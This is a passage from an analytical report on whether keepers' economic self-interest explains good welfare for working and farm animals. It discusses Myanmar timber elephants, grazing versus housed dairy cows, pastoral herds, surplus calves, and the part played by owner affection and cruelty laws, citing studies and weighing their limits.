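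When the researchers asked mahouts how they felt about seeing a calf in the breast band, 63% chose "pity, but it is necessary". Most of those who thought rewards alone would not work feared for their safety. That fear is reasonable, since elephants used to kill 10 to 20 of the enterprise's mahouts a year. An elephant's strength makes it valuable, but it also gives handlers a reason to break the animal in by force, whereas a farmer has little to fear from a herding dog he trains gently.

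Later taming would probably save lives. Calves born in December, which were the youngest when taming began, were 1.7 times as likely to die as those born in January. But Crawley and colleagues note that a bigger calf is more dangerous and takes longer to tame, and that waiting keeps its mother away from some kinds of work. They think a delay would need subsidies, so here the keeper's interests conflict with the calf's.

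### Mothers, milk and the value of a calf

Mar and colleagues followed 975 calves born alive to camp-born mothers between 1960 and 1999, and 25.6% died before age five. Accidents such as falls, drownings and snake bites caused 42% of the deaths. Another 26% resulted from the mother's lack of milk or the calf's weakness. The two causes overlap, because a hungry calf often strays from its mother to look for food and gets hurt.

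An estimated 52% of first-born calves reached age five, compared with 78% of later calves, although the margin of error is wide. Calves born soon after a sibling were also more likely to die, perhaps because their mothers had not recovered. Mar and colleagues recommend extra food and less work for first-time and older mothers. But they did not compare mothers with heavier and lighter workloads, so the link between a mother's work and her calf's death is a plausible guess. The evidence linking food to calf deaths is stronger but still indirect.

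A newborn elephant is 17 years from full work, which makes extra food for its nursing mother a less attractive investment than the price of a grown elephant suggests. At 5% interest, an elephant worth $10,000 at 17 is worth about $4,400 at birth, before subtracting the cost of raising it or allowing for the chance that it dies. A calf was probably worth even less while the enterprise could catch a teenage elephant in the forest.

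Calves born in the 1970s were over three times as likely to die at taming age as those born after 2000. Better veterinary care and gentler handling may explain more of this improvement than the ban on routine capture, which should have made calves more valuable by making them harder to replace. Nearly all the calves born in the 1990s reached taming age after the ban, yet they died at that age about as often as those born in the 1980s.

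### Self-interest, state rules and the forest

The same limits apply to every elephant the enterprise owns, so we can't tell from its records how the animals would fare without those limits. Private owners keep many of Myanmar's other working elephants, and equally good records of those elephants would provide a test. The longer manuscript by Clubb and colleagues reports median female lifespans of about 45 years in some well-managed captive populations in southern India and Sri Lanka, which suggests that long lives don't depend on Myanmar's particular rules.

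The rules may also serve the owner's self-interest. A camp manager under pressure to deliver timber, like a London cabman with a hired horse, has reason to overwork an animal he doesn't own, so limits on hours and tonnage keep staff from damaging the owner's property. Retirement is harder to explain this way, because a 60-year-old elephant hauls nothing, and attachment or custom may play a part. But retirement also costs the owner little, since a retired elephant can still find much of its own food.

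Free forage probably explains more of the elephants' daily welfare than either the rules or their replacement cost. Because of it, an idle elephant costs little beyond its mahout's wages, which removes much of the pressure that led horse owners to overwork their animals. By comparison, resting a horse for four months would have cost the Stag Brewery about £17. The forest also provides exercise, company and mates at no cost to the enterprise.

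Calves at the taming camps can't forage for themselves at first, so the mahouts gather fodder for them. If the enterprise had to feed 3,000 elephants this way all year, it would have a strong reason to keep fewer and work each one harder.

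## Pasture dairying and herding: when freedom is the cheap option

A grazing cow is cheap to keep for much the same reason as a timber elephant that feeds itself in the forest. She walks to the grass, eats it where it grows and spreads her own manure. If she lives in a barn, somebody has to mow the grass, store it, carry it to her and cart the manure away. Where land is cheap and feed, buildings and labour are expensive, a dairy farmer saves money by letting his cows walk about, graze and keep company with one another, even if he doesn't care whether they enjoy it.

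If prices explain the cows' freedom, we would expect farmers to take it away when prices change, and many have. Farms where cows graze most of their feed now supply only 10–15% of the world's dairy products, according to an estimate cited in *The defining characteristics of pasture-based systems in temperate regions* (Horan, Stirling and colleagues, 2026).

### What brings cows indoors

Ireland has some of the cheapest grass in Europe. *Why grazed grass still wins on feed costs*, from Teagasc, the country's farm research and advisory body, puts grazed grass at about 14 cents per kilogram of dry matter (feed minus its water), compared with about 42 cents for concentrates, the grain-based feeds that farmers buy in. An earlier Teagasc estimate (2024) was €94 per tonne of grass grown, including a land charge of €618 a hectare. On fields that grow 10 to 13 tonnes a hectare, land makes up half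 to two-thirds of the total, so the low cost of grass depends on cheap land.

The grass also has to keep growing. Horan and colleagues say a grazing farm needs more than ten tonnes of good grass per hectare over a long season, which usually requires rain every month and summers that average below 22°C.

A housed cow can eat a richer diet and give more milk. In the example below, feed costs 12 cents a kilogram for the grazing cow, who also needs some stored grass in winter, and 22 cents for the housed cow, who eats a mixture of silage and grain. The 22-cent price is close to the Belgian price in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis*, a paper on milking robots. The yields, quantities and other costs are invented.

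| Per cow per year | Grazing | Indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | 5,500 litres | 9,000 litres |
| Feed | €600 | €1,540 |
| Buildings, machinery, labour and other costs | €700 | €1,100 |
| Profit with milk at 35 cents a litre | €625 | €510 |
| Profit with milk at 45 cents a litre | €1,175 | €1,410 |

Keeping a cow indoors costs €1,340 more than keeping her on pasture and yields 3,500 litres more milk, so the farmer brings her in once milk sells for more than about 38 cents a litre. If the price rises to 45 cents, the cow becomes more valuable to him, but she loses her pasture because housing her is now more profitable.

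Rent can have the same effect. With milk at 35 cents, grazing earns the farmer €115 more per cow. If each cow grazes 0.4 hectares, a rent increase of about €290 a hectare would cancel that advantage, provided the price of bought feed doesn't rise too.

In real comparisons, the more profitable system also depends on feed and milk prices. *Some challenges and opportunities for grazing dairy cows on temperate pastures* describes work by Tozer, Bargo and Muller, who found that indoor feeding earned more than grazing with concentrates. When they varied the prices, grazing earned more in 17 of 49 scenarios, those that combined expensive feed with cheap milk. The Irish Farmers Journal reports that a high milk price in 2025 encouraged farmers in Ireland to feed extra concentrates. That is the direction the example predicts, though the farmers may not have housed their cows for longer.

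Dairy farmers have other reasons to build barns. Cows have to return to the milking parlour, usually twice a day, so a farmer who doubles his herd may own enough grass but not have enough of it within walking distance. *The Influence of Different Types of Outdoor Access on Dairy Cattle Behavior* notes that access to pasture gets harder to provide as farms grow. *Canadian dairy farmer views about animal welfare* reports that many farmers saw benefits in pasture, including freedom and healthier hooves, but were reluctant to use it because they expected production to fall.

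The move indoors is also hard to reverse. Once a farmer has paid for a barn, he saves little by leaving it empty. If he has also bred cows for very high yields, they may not be able to eat enough grass to sustain those yields. A fall in the milk price that would once have kept cows outside may therefore not be enough to bring them back out.

*Welfare of dairy cows*, a 2023 opinion from the European Food Safety Authority, reports that farmers in several EU countries have been switching to year-round housing since about the 1990s. It puts the share of cows that graze for at least part of the year at roughly 95–100% in Ireland, 25% in Denmark and 5% in the Czech Republic. The Swedish figure is 100%, but the law there requires summer grazing, so it isn't evidence of what farmers do out of self-interest. Cows that graze because shoppers pay extra for pasture-fed milk aren't evidence of this either.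 Most Irish cows are good evidence, since grazing would pay their owners even at the ordinary price of milk.

### Healthier cows

Grazing appears to be good for cows' health. Arnott, Ferris and O'Connell (2016) reviewed the research in *Welfare of dairy cows in continuously housed and pasture-based production systems* and found that grazing cows had less lameness, fewer leg injuries, less mastitis (udder infection) and lower mortality than cows housed all year. Their slides on the review, *Welfare of dairy cows in continuously housed versus pasture-based systems*, report that 15% of cows were lame on grazing farms and 39% on fully housed ones. In one comparison, 31% of grazing cows and 51% of confined cows had at least one case of clinical mastitis.

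Mee and Boyle, in *Assessing whether dairy cow welfare is “better” in pasture-based than in confinement-based* (2020), reached much the same view of lameness, mastitis and mortality. They add that grazing cows are less likely to be culled (removed from the herd, usually for slaughter). They warn that good management may matter as much as the choice between barn and pasture.

In the largest recent survey, *The relationship between lameness prevalence and pasture access in 659 dairy herds in Germany* (Tillack, Merle and colleagues, 2024), vets scored how cows walked. On the median farm, 29.4% were lame. Lameness was 1.5–2% lower for each extra hour a day at pasture between two and ten hours, averaged over the year, with no further drop beyond ten. Farmers who graze their cows may differ in other ways from those who don't, so a survey can't show that pasture itself caused the difference.

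Lameness hardly changed with the season on farms with no pasture. On farms offering more than three hours of pasture, it was highest in spring, after the winter indoors, and lowest in autumn, after months of grazing. This fits the idea that soft, clean ground helps cows' feet. But the vets visited each farm only once, so the pattern comes from comparing different farms in different months. Lameness was worst in autumn on farms offering up to three hours, though most of these kept only their dry cows (those between milking periods) outside. Tillack and colleagues also say that the vets agreed only moderately on the scores, and that the few cows they scored on grass may have looked less lame than they were.

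Lameness costs a farmer money through lost milk, treatment and sometimes the loss of the cow. Nearly a third of the cows on a typical German farm were lame anyway, so the expense was evidently not enough to make farmers prevent it. Cows that graze walk better, and they graze partly because their owners wanted cheap feed.

The evidence on lying down is less clear. Cows value rest highly, and Arnott, Ferris and O'Connell list better lying times as a benefit of pasture. But according to the European opinion, cows with pasture lay down for less time each day in most studies, perhaps because grazing takes longer than eating from a trough. Both could be right, because a cow on soft ground may rest in fewer, longer bouts and still spend fewer hours lying down. Total lying time is therefore a poor measure for choosing between the two systems.

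### How hard a cow will push

Health records don't show whether cows want to be outside. When researchers let cows choose, their choice depends on the time of day, the weather and the food. In five of the six studies that Arnott, Ferris and O'Connell summarise in their slides, cows spent between 54% and 71% of their time at pasture, and more at night, while in the sixth they spent 8%.

Walking through an open door takes a cow almost no effort, so her preference for pasture might be slight. *Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed* (von Keyserlingk, Cestari and colleagues, 2017) tested how hard cows would work to get there. The researchers trained 22 pregnant Holsteins to push open a weighted gate to reach fresh feed after milking, when cows are especially keen to eat. The gate started at 7 kg, and the researchers added 7 kg a day until the cows stopped pushing. They then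 repeated the test with the gate on the way out to pasture.

The most weight the cows would push averaged 36.9 kg for feed and 31.2 kg for pasture, and 59% of them pushed at least as hard for pasture as for feed. They already had fresh feed in the barn during the pasture test, so hunger doesn't explain the result. They pushed harder for pasture in the evening (29.3 kg) than in the morning (23.6 kg), probably because the sun made the field uncomfortable by day.

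The paper's title claims slightly more than its data support. The difference between feed and pasture was not statistically significant, but with so few cows this doesn't show that they valued the two equally. The published test implies a 95% range from about 2 kg in favour of pasture to about 13 kg in favour of feed. Every cow also did the feed test first, so all had more practice at pushing when they worked for pasture. The experiment does show that cows want pasture strongly, since they pushed most of the weight for it that they pushed for a meal.

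Whether pasture puts a cow in a better mood is harder to test. One method relies on the finding that people in a good mood tend to expect good things from an ambiguous signal, as many other animals seem to. Crump, Jenkins and colleagues (2021), in *Optimism and pasture access in dairy cows*, taught 29 cows that a bucket on one side of a pen held food and one on the other side was empty. Then they sometimes put a bucket in between. A cow that walked up to it quickly presumably expected food.

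Each cow spent 18 days indoors full time and 18 days with pasture from 4 p.m. to 10 a.m. Half the herd had pasture first. Pasture made no detectable difference to the cows' optimism about the in-between buckets, although the researchers had expected it to increase. The cows did take longer to reach the bucket they knew held food when they had pasture, at 6.38 seconds compared with 6.28 seconds without it.

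Crump and colleagues interpret the slower walk as a good sign. They argue that an animal with many pleasures gets less excited about any one of them, so the cows with pasture were probably happier. They checked whether these cows were just less hungry and found no sign of it. But the difference was a tenth of a second over 11 metres, and they had predicted that the cows with pasture would approach faster. If they would have read a faster approach as optimism and also read a slower one as contentment, the test could hardly have produced evidence against pasture. In an earlier report on the same experiment, the cows with pasture lay down for longer and were less restless, which is better evidence that they were comfortable.

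The cows also took the test indoors in the middle of the day. Pasture may improve a cow's mood only while she is on it, which would still matter a great deal to an animal that spends most of the year outside.

### Heat, worms and hunger

Cows in a field have no roof, and on hot days they may suffer heat stress and have to compete for shade and water. They lie down less on wet ground, and grazing exposes them to more internal parasites, including stomach worms and liver flukes. The European opinion also cites a finding that lameness rose by 5% for each extra kilometre an hour at which the herd moved to or from milking. Rough tracks make this worse, and a farmhand who hurries the herd may never connect the pace with a sore foot a month later.

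Some of these problems are cheap to fix, and even an indifferent farmer will fix them if they lose him enough milk. A few trees or a smoother track may pay for themselves. Shelter that makes a cow more comfortable on a cold night without increasing her milk doesn't pay for itself, and *Assessing dairy cow welfare during the grazing and housing periods* notes that cows at pasture rarely have shelter from rain, wind or heat.

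Hunger is the drawback most closely tied to profit. Cows given plenty of grass leave more of it uneaten, and the leftover grass loses quality as it ages. Horan and colleagues recommend that farmers have the herd graze down to 4–5 cm, because each extra centimetre left standing wastes about 250 kg of dry matter per hectare. They report that profit per hectare is highest when the herd eats the most grass per hectare. At that point, each cow may be eating less than she wants. A farmer can gain by adding a cow even if the others then eat a little less, just as an egg producer can gain by adding hens to a crowded building.

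Grazing cows show signs of running short of energy, particularly high-yielding ones soon after calving. Mee and Boyle list malnutrition among the risks of pasture but note that nobody can measure a cow's hunger directly. A thin cow may be hungry, or she may be eating plenty and using the energy to make milk. Grazing does not always make cows thin. In *Welfare on Dairy Cows in Different Housing Systems*, 5 of 15 cows at pasture were thin, compared with 10 of 15 in each of two indoor systems, though the samples were too small for a firm conclusion.

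A cow on a well-run grazing farm very probably has a life worth living while she is there. She is lame less often than a housed cow, has company, and spends much of her day grazing on pasture, which she would work hard to reach. Her owner's interest in cheap feed is enough to explain most of this.

### Herds on open land

Cattle herders such as the Borana of southern Ethiopia and reindeer herders such as the Nenets of north-western Siberia depend even more on animals that feed themselves. Nobody could afford to house these herds and bring them feed. The animals walk long distances, live in mixed groups and choose much of what they eat.

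Herders usually keep their female animals for many years. A Borana cow has her first calf at about the age of four, and her milk then feeds a family for much longer than her meat would. Grazing one more cow on shared land costs her owner little, so he has little reason to slaughter her while she still calves, and she may live well past ten. Many herders are also attached to their cattle, but milk and calves alone would be reason enough to keep her.

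Her calves also rebuild the herd after a disaster, so keeping every fertile female is a form of insurance. In *Cattle population dynamics in the southern Ethiopian rangelands, 1980–97* (2002), Solomon Desta and Layne Coppock reported that around two-fifths of the Borana's cattle died in each of the droughts of 1983–85 and 1991–93. If a family with 50 cattle lost 20 and the remaining 30 increased by 7% a year (an invented rate), the herd would take about seven and a half years to recover, by which time the next drought might have begun. If the family had sold half its cattle before the drought, it would have had only 15 left.

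But when every family insures itself this way, more cattle compete for the same grass in a drought. Desta and Coppock think overcrowding helped cause the losses, while some other researchers put more of the blame on the weather. If overcrowding matters, the cheap grazing that gives cattle their long lives also makes them more likely to starve.

Few of these cattle reach old age. If each major drought killed two-fifths of the cattle and the risk were the same for every animal, only 36% would survive two droughts. Those that die often starve over weeks or months. Selling a cow early would spare her this, but in a drought everyone tries to sell at once, and thin animals sell for very little. Her owner does better to keep her and hope for rain, since a cow that barely survives can calve again. Her value to her owner, which protects her in good years, can therefore prolong her hunger in a drought.

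Winter does similar damage to reindeer. In November 2013, rain fell on the snow of the Yamal Peninsula and froze, and the Nenets' reindeer couldn't dig through the ice to the plants underneath. Bruce Forbes and colleagues, in *Sea ice, rain-on-snow and tundra reindeer nomadism in Arctic Russia* (2016), put the deaths at about 61,000 out of some 275,000 reindeer. A smaller disaster in 2006 had killed about 20,000. The herders had every reason to save their animals but no way to feed so many on the open tundra.

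Herders' animals have more freedom than almost any others in this report, but also some of the worst deaths. Wild reindeer and antelope starve in bad years too, so the herders are less to blame, but their animals suffer no less. A cow that grazes for ten years and then starves for two months may still have had a life worth living, though this is much less likely for a calf born just before a drought.

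### Animals that can leave

A reindeer on open tundra can walk away from its herder, unlike a fenced cow, which has to accept whatever its owner provides. In principle this should protect the reindeer, because the herder will lose it if life with him becomes worse than life without him by more than the trouble of leaving.

Reindeer can leave their herders because they can live without people. In western Alaska in the 1990s, thousands of herded reindeer left with migrating caribou, which belong to the same species, and some owners lost nearly their whole herd. Herders give reindeer reasons to stay. In parts of the Siberian forest they light smoky fires in summer, and the reindeer gather round to escape the mosquitoes. The herders also offer salt and keep wolves away.

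A herder can also make it harder for animals to leave, which may be cheaper than making their lives better. He can use dogs or fences, or hang a heavy piece of wood round the neck of a reindeer that wanders. Evenki herders in Siberia tie up calves near the camp so that the mothers come back to be milked. East African herders keep young calves at the homestead for the same reason, and the cows return in the evening.

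Cattle on the Borana plateau have little to gain by leaving. In the dry season, many depend on deep wells from which men lift water by hand, and herders often water them only every third day. Even a thirsty cow stays, because if she strayed she would be thirstier, having to find water by herself, and would also have to avoid lions and hyenas.

The ability to stray therefore gives an animal at most the kind of life it could have had on its own, which is worth something to a reindeer but very little to a Borana cow in the dry season. An animal's staying also doesn't show that the herder treats it well, since it may stay with a harsh keeper because it knows the place or because he has its calf.

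Comparing herds might show how much the threat of losing animals affects how herders treat them. If the threat improves treatment, herders with wild reindeer nearby should offer more salt, smoke and good grazing than herders on islands that no wild reindeer visit. If the herders near wild reindeer mainly use more dogs and fences instead, the threat has reduced their animals' freedom.

### Cows that leave early and calves nobody needs

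A dairy cow can live for about twenty years, but hardly any do. The Irish Farmers Journal (2025) reports that the supply of young females to replace Irish dairy cows had fallen from 26% in 2015 to just under 20%. If a herd stays the same size and a fifth of its cows leave each year, a cow gives milk for five years on average. She has her first calf at about two, so she leaves at about seven. In many indoor herds a third of the cows leave each year, so a cow leaves at about five.

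Grazing gives farmers another reason to cull. The herd has to calve within a few weeks in spring so that the cows need the most feed when the grass grows fastest. A cow that doesn't conceive during the short breeding season will calve late or not at all, and many farmers send her to slaughter even if she is healthy.

A dairy cow must calve about once a year to keep giving milk. Most dairy farmers take the calf away within a day or so because they want to sell the milk it would drink. They do this even on grazing farms, where open pasture would make it physically easy for cow and calf to stay together. Crump and colleagues cite a study in which calves responded more pessimistically to ambiguous signals after separation from their mothers.

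A cow kept for five years has about five calves. One replaces her, and the other four are surplus to the milking herd. If farmers kept each cow for eight years instead, seven of her eight calves would be surplus. Longer lives are good for the cows, but a smaller share of their calves can then join the herd.

What happens to the calves not kept for milking depends on what they will sell for. Farmers raise some for beef and sell others for veal. In New Zealand, where most dairy cows graze, farmers have sent well over a million calves a year to slaughter, many of them only a few days old. Spring calving adds to the problem by producing nearly all the year's calves at once. Farmers also tend to choose small cows that graze efficiently, and these cows' male calves make poor beef. Rearing them would use grass that could feed another milking cow.

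Suppose the farmer kills all four surplus calves at a week old. Four of the five animals needed for the cow's milk then live for only a week, but their four weeks combined are about 1% of the total time lived, because the cow lives for seven years. A grazing farm therefore looks very good when judged by time lived and much worse when judged by the number of lives.

Male calves in a Borana herd have better prospects. Many East African cows won't release their milk unless their calf suckles first, so a herder who wants milk has to keep the calf alive, whatever its sex. The calf still has to share the milk with the herder's family, and many calves die in their first year. But a young male that survives costs little to graze, and it may live for several years before its owner needs money and sells it.

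Dairy farmers have started to change which calves are born by using sex-sorted semen to get the few daughters they need and mating the other cows to beef bulls. Every cow still has to calve, so this doesn't reduce the number of surplus calves, but a half-beef calf is worth rearing where a pure dairy male often isn't. It may spend a year or two on grass if land is cheap enough, or in a feedlot if it isn't.

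## Affection, and the concern of outsiders

The price of grass explains why Irish cows spend the summer outdoors, but cost alone doesn't explain why one in eight Australian owners would spend over AU$5,000 to get a herding dog back to work, which is more than an ordinary dog costs to replace. Keepers who wanted only an animal's work or milk have often become fond of it, and people who never kept a working animal have campaigned to protect other people's. This affection and campaigning have probably improved many animals' lives. They also make it harder to find a counterexample, because an animal with a fond keeper may have lived well only because of that fondness.

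### How a user becomes attached

The sociologist Rhoda Wilkie interviewed 52 people in north-east Scotland who bred, fattened, sold, treated or slaughtered livestock. *Working with Sentient Property* (Bayer, 2011) reviews her resulting book, *Livestock/Deadstock*. A breeder may keep a cow for ten years and come to know her as an individual. A finisher, who fattens cattle for slaughter, has them for about three months. They need little from him except feed, and he tends to see them as a herd.

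Wilkie's earlier paper, *Sentient commodities and productive paradoxes* (2005), reports the same contrast and adds that any animal that breaks the routine can stand out and become more than "just an animal". A calf that needs bottle-feeding would be an example, because somebody has to handle it several times a day.

Wilkie compared people in different jobs and did not follow the same people over time. Breeding cows stay longer than finishing cattle and are further from slaughter, so we can't tell from her interviews whether length of stay or distance from slaughter matters more. It may also be that people who dislike getting attached choose to be finishers. Bayer wonders whether the findings would hold outside a region known for its beef.

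The number of animals per keeper probably matters too, if only because it limits the time he has for each. A keeper who divided an eight-hour day equally among his animals could give each of 50 cows nearly ten minutes, each of 4,000 pigs about seven seconds, or each of 30,000 hens about one second. Wilkie's hobby farmers had small herds and usually another income. Many insisted that their animals had to "pay their own way", yet they named them and treated them partly as pets.

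*The Nuer* (1940), by the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, describes strong attachment to cattle among herders in what is now South Sudan who depended on them for food. Households had about ten cattle each. They milked the cows morning and evening and lit smoky dung fires to keep mosquitoes off the herd. A young man took a name from his favourite ox, made up songs about it and hung tassels from its horns. The fires may have helped the cows give more milk, but the songs had no such benefit. The Nuer rarely killed cattle only for meat but ate any that died, and they had a saying that the eyes and heart are sad at such a death but the teeth and stomach are glad.

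Elephant handlers can be attached to an animal they also fear. Piers Locke, an anthropologist who apprenticed himself to handlers at a government stable in Nepal, describes men who dominate an elephant, treat it as a companion and revere it as a god. Such bonds may be getting rarer in Myanmar. Crawley and colleagues reported in 2019 that the handlers of timber elephants there were mostly in their early twenties, had about three years' experience and often changed elephants within a year.

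### Infant-like faces

People may also become attached to some animals more easily than others. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1943 that certain features of small children make adults want to look after them, and that animals with the same features have the same effect. These features included a large head, a domed forehead, big low-set eyes, chubby cheeks and a rounded body. *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024) reviews the research on this idea.

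In the standard experiment, Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of babies. When they enlarged the eyes and forehead and shrank the nose and mouth, people rated the babies as cuter and felt more motivated to take care of them. In *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception* (2014), Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues made similar changes to pictures of people, dogs and cats, both adult and young. When they showed 50 British children aged three to six a more and a less infantile version of each face side by side, the children looked longer at the more infantile one, whatever the species.

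These experiments show that the features caused the response, since the two versions of a face differed in nothing else. But someone who looks at a picture or calls it cute would not necessarily pay a vet. Kawaguchi and Waller also note that researchers use "baby schema" to mean either infants in general or particular facial proportions, and that brain-imaging results conflict. In one study of Barbary macaques, people did not find the more infantile faces cuter.

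Lorenz thought only some animals have this appeal. His well-known drawing contrasts a Pekinese, which has it, with a hound, which does not. An adult horse or cow, with its long muzzle, looks more like the hound. Infant-like features may help explain why people become fond of puppies and calves, but they explain less about a farmer's attachment to a ten-year-old cow.

Infant-like features also offer little protection by themselves. A newly hatched chick is round, soft, clumsy and large-headed, yet hatcheries kill male chicks by the billion. *Individuals with Psychopathic Traits and Poor Attitudes towards Animals* reports that some people can identify infant-like features but give them less attention than others do.

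### Gaze and oxytocin

A dog may also gain people's affection by looking at them. In 2015, Miho Nagasawa and colleagues tested whether a dog's gaze raises its owner's oxytocin, a hormone involved in the bond between mother and infant (described in MacLean and Hare, 2015, *Dogs hijack the human bonding pathway*). They measured oxytocin in the urine of thirty owners and their dogs before and after each pair spent time together. It rose most in the owners whose dogs gazed at them most, and it rose in those dogs too. Wolves and the people who had raised them showed no such pattern.

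In a second experiment, the researchers gave dogs oxytocin. Female dogs then gazed at their owners for longer, and the owners' oxytocin rose. Male dogs showed no such effect. MacLean and Hare suggest that dogs have taken over a mechanism that evolved to bond mothers with their infants.

*Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds* (Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the data from the first experiment and found no significant difference between dogs and wolves in how gaze related to oxytocin. Women made up 82% of the dog owners but 55% of the wolf owners, and oxytocin rose in women with either animal but not in men. With only 11 wolves, the experiment had a 71% chance of failing to detect an effect of gaze on oxytocin as strong as the one in dogs.

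Later experiments have raised doubts about whether oxytocin rises at all. Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship*, had 20 women stroke and talk to their own dogs for 15 minutes. On other days, each woman did the same with a dog she knew only slightly, and someone her own dog knew only slightly stroked and talked to it. Oxytocin did not rise overall in dogs or owners, and a close bond made no difference. *Canine Endogenous Oxytocin Responses to Dog-Walking and Affiliative Human–Dog Interactions* also reports no substantial change in 26 dogs, however strong their owners considered the bond. Journals are also more likely to publish positive findings, which may have made the early results look more secure than they were.

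This casts doubt on one account of how the attachment forms, not on the attachment itself. The first experiments tested people with their own companion animals, so even if the results hold up, they can't show whether a shepherd who wanted only a worker becomes fond of his dog because it looks at him.

### Belief and body condition in Senegal

Very few studies compare what owners think of their working animals with how the animals are doing. Seck, Carder and colleagues (2024), in *Working horse welfare in Senegal is linked to owner's socioeconomic status*, assessed 299 horses, nine in ten of which did farm work. They asked owners how strongly they believed that horses have minds and feelings, and recorded each household's size, income, possessions and schooling. Horses whose owners held this belief more strongly were in better body condition. So were horses from larger and richer households,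 but the link with belief was the clearest of the three.

Belief did not predict whether a horse had wounds or sores, or how it scored for signs of poor welfare. It was also not linked to better surroundings, such as shelter and space, which were instead associated with how well the family could cover its own needs. The horses were fairly healthy compared with those in similar studies, so there may have been too little bad treatment to detect an effect of belief.

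The study found only correlations. Believing that a horse feels hunger may lead its owner to feed it better, but a well-fed horse is also livelier, which may persuade its owner that it has feelings. Owners may also have answered to please Brooke, the charity for working horses and donkeys that ran the study. On a questionnaire about compassion, 87% of owners scored at least 98 out of 100, so Seck and colleagues left that questionnaire out of the analysis. Answers meant to please the charity would normally hide a link between belief and body condition, but they could create one if owners with better-fed horses were also keener to please it.

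Good body condition also serves the owner's interest, because a thin horse pulls less. An owner who pities a hungry horse and one who wants it strong for ploughing will both feed it. A link between belief and some comfort that adds nothing to the horse's work would be stronger evidence. The closest thing to this in the study was the horse's surroundings, and belief made no difference there.

Seck and colleagues cite a Chilean study in which more empathetic owners had healthier working horses, and another in which more empathetic farmers had cattle with fewer skin wounds. Both findings are also correlations. *Welfare Status of Working Horses and Owners' Perceptions of Their Animals*, also from Chile, finds that owners can see a horse as both a tool and an object of affection. In *Examining Canadian Equine Industry Participants' Perceptions of Horses and Their Welfare*, DuBois, Nakonechny and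 colleagues (2018) surveyed 901 people who work with or keep horses. Nearly all strongly believed that horses feel pain and fear, but their answers about specific welfare problems rarely reflected this belief.

### What fondness pays for

The invented keeper in the earlier example shows how much difference a little affection can make. With his new technique, an animal given *c* units of care produces output worth 500 + 40√*c*, and the care costs 5*c*. Suppose the keeper is also fond of the animal and values its comfort as if it earned him some extra money.

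| Extra value he puts on its comfort | Care | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 580 |
| 10√*c* | 25 | 575 |
| 60√*c* | 100 | 400 |

A slight fondness raises care by more than half and costs the keeper less than 1% of his profit, because the first few units of care beyond the indifferent keeper's 16 bring in nearly as much as they cost. The example assumed that a life is worth living from 25 units upwards, so here a slight fondness is enough to make the animal's life worth living. Restoring the 100 units of the old method takes much stronger feelings and costs him 180.

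Competition may therefore drive out very generous keepers while leaving mildly kind ones in business. It also makes a keeper's profits a poor guide to his motives. Someone who read the first two keepers' accounts could easily think both men were indifferent to their animals.

How owners treat an animal at the end of its working life is a better test of affection, because the animal no longer earns anything. Australian owners kept many of their retired herding dogs, though they kept some for breeding. The breeders Wilkie studied nearly always sent a cow to slaughter once she stopped producing calves, even if they had kept her for ten years. Some preferred not to think about it. One woman told Wilkie that she delivered her animals healthy and looked for the cheque the next day, but could not watch them being shot.

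The dog owners weren't necessarily fonder of their animals. An old dog costs about AU$700 a year to keep, may live only a few more years and has no resale value. On a dairy farm with 100 cows, about 20 leave the herd each year at the age of seven. If the farmer kept them all until they died at 20, he would eventually have 260 retired cows. At €300 a year each for feed, half the figure used earlier for a grazing cow in milk, they would cost €78,000 a year. The whole herd's profit in the same example was €62,500, or €625 per milking cow. He might keep one favourite, but however fond he was of his cows, he couldn't afford to retire them all.

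### Cruelty laws and the people behind them

Working animals also had defenders who neither owned nor drove them. In 1641 the Massachusetts Bay colony forbade cruelty to animals kept for human use, and let people driving cattle long distances rest tired or hungry animals on open land. In Britain, Richard Martin, an Irish landowner and member of Parliament, secured an act in 1822 that let magistrates fine anyone who cruelly beat or ill-treated a horse, donkey, cow or sheep. Two years later, he and other campaigners, including the anti-slavery politician William Wilberforce, founded the society that became the RSPCA. It paid inspectors to catch offenders and bring them to court.

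Henry Bergh founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals in New York in 1866. Horses there pulled overcrowded streetcars over icy, salted streets. Bergh stopped streetcars and held up the traffic behind them until the extra passengers got off, and newspapers ridiculed him for it.

These campaigners mostly pursued people who gained by overworking an animal or lost little by hurting it, rather than the sadists Rollin thought cruelty laws were meant for. A streetcar company collected an extra fare from every passenger it squeezed in, and a cabman with a hired horse did not pay for its injuries. The maximum fine in Britain was £5, two-thirds of the £7 10s that a tradesman risked losing by working an old cab horse to death. But if inspectors caught one offence in 100, the expected fine was at most a shilling, so the law probably worked best on busy streets where an inspector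 might be watching.

It is hard to say how much the horses gained, because records of convictions show how active the inspectors were but not how many horses were lame before and after. Some laws clearly went beyond the owner's interest. California banned docking horses' tails in 1905, although docking kept the tail from tangling in the driving reins.

The 1822 act did not cover dogs, cats or poultry, and the courts decided that it did not cover bulls. Parliament added dogs and bulls in 1835, when it also banned animal baiting. The 1822 act did not restrict hunting. William Windham, an opponent of an earlier bill, had complained in 1809 that it would punish the poor for cruelty while the rich went on hunting.

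Animals out of public view, such as pit ponies, gained much less, and cruelty laws written to stop abuse in the street did little about how animals were housed. A court can tell that a carter who flogs a fallen horse is being cruel, but a farmer who crowds his hens can say that he does it to produce eggs, as his neighbours do. Many American states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws, which in effect lets the industry decide what counts as cruelty. The federal government does not apply the Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958 to chickens, by far the most numerous land animals that Americans slaughter.

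Outsiders today also try to change what owners believe. *Evaluation of long-term welfare initiatives on working equid welfare* compares Mexican communities where welfare organisations had done a lot of work, a little or none. Owners were more likely to believe that their horses, donkeys and mules have emotions in communities with a lot of work than in those with a little. But communities with a lot of work did not differ detectably from those with none, so it isn't clear that the organisations changed owners' beliefs.

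### Does affection disqualify a case?

A case is a counterexample only if the keeper's interest in the yield explains the good treatment, so cases that depend on affection or law don't qualify. A herding dog's comfortable retirement isn't evidence of how an indifferent owner would treat it. Most Irish cows, however, would still graze if their owners felt nothing for them.

Other cases fall between these, with affection and self-interest both playing a part. Slight affection is hard to rule out because it requires so little of a keeper. The best evidence comes from keepers who had little chance to become attached, such as a finisher with cattle on cheap grass. Brewery horses and herding dogs are weaker evidence, since almost everyone who wrote about them also admired them.

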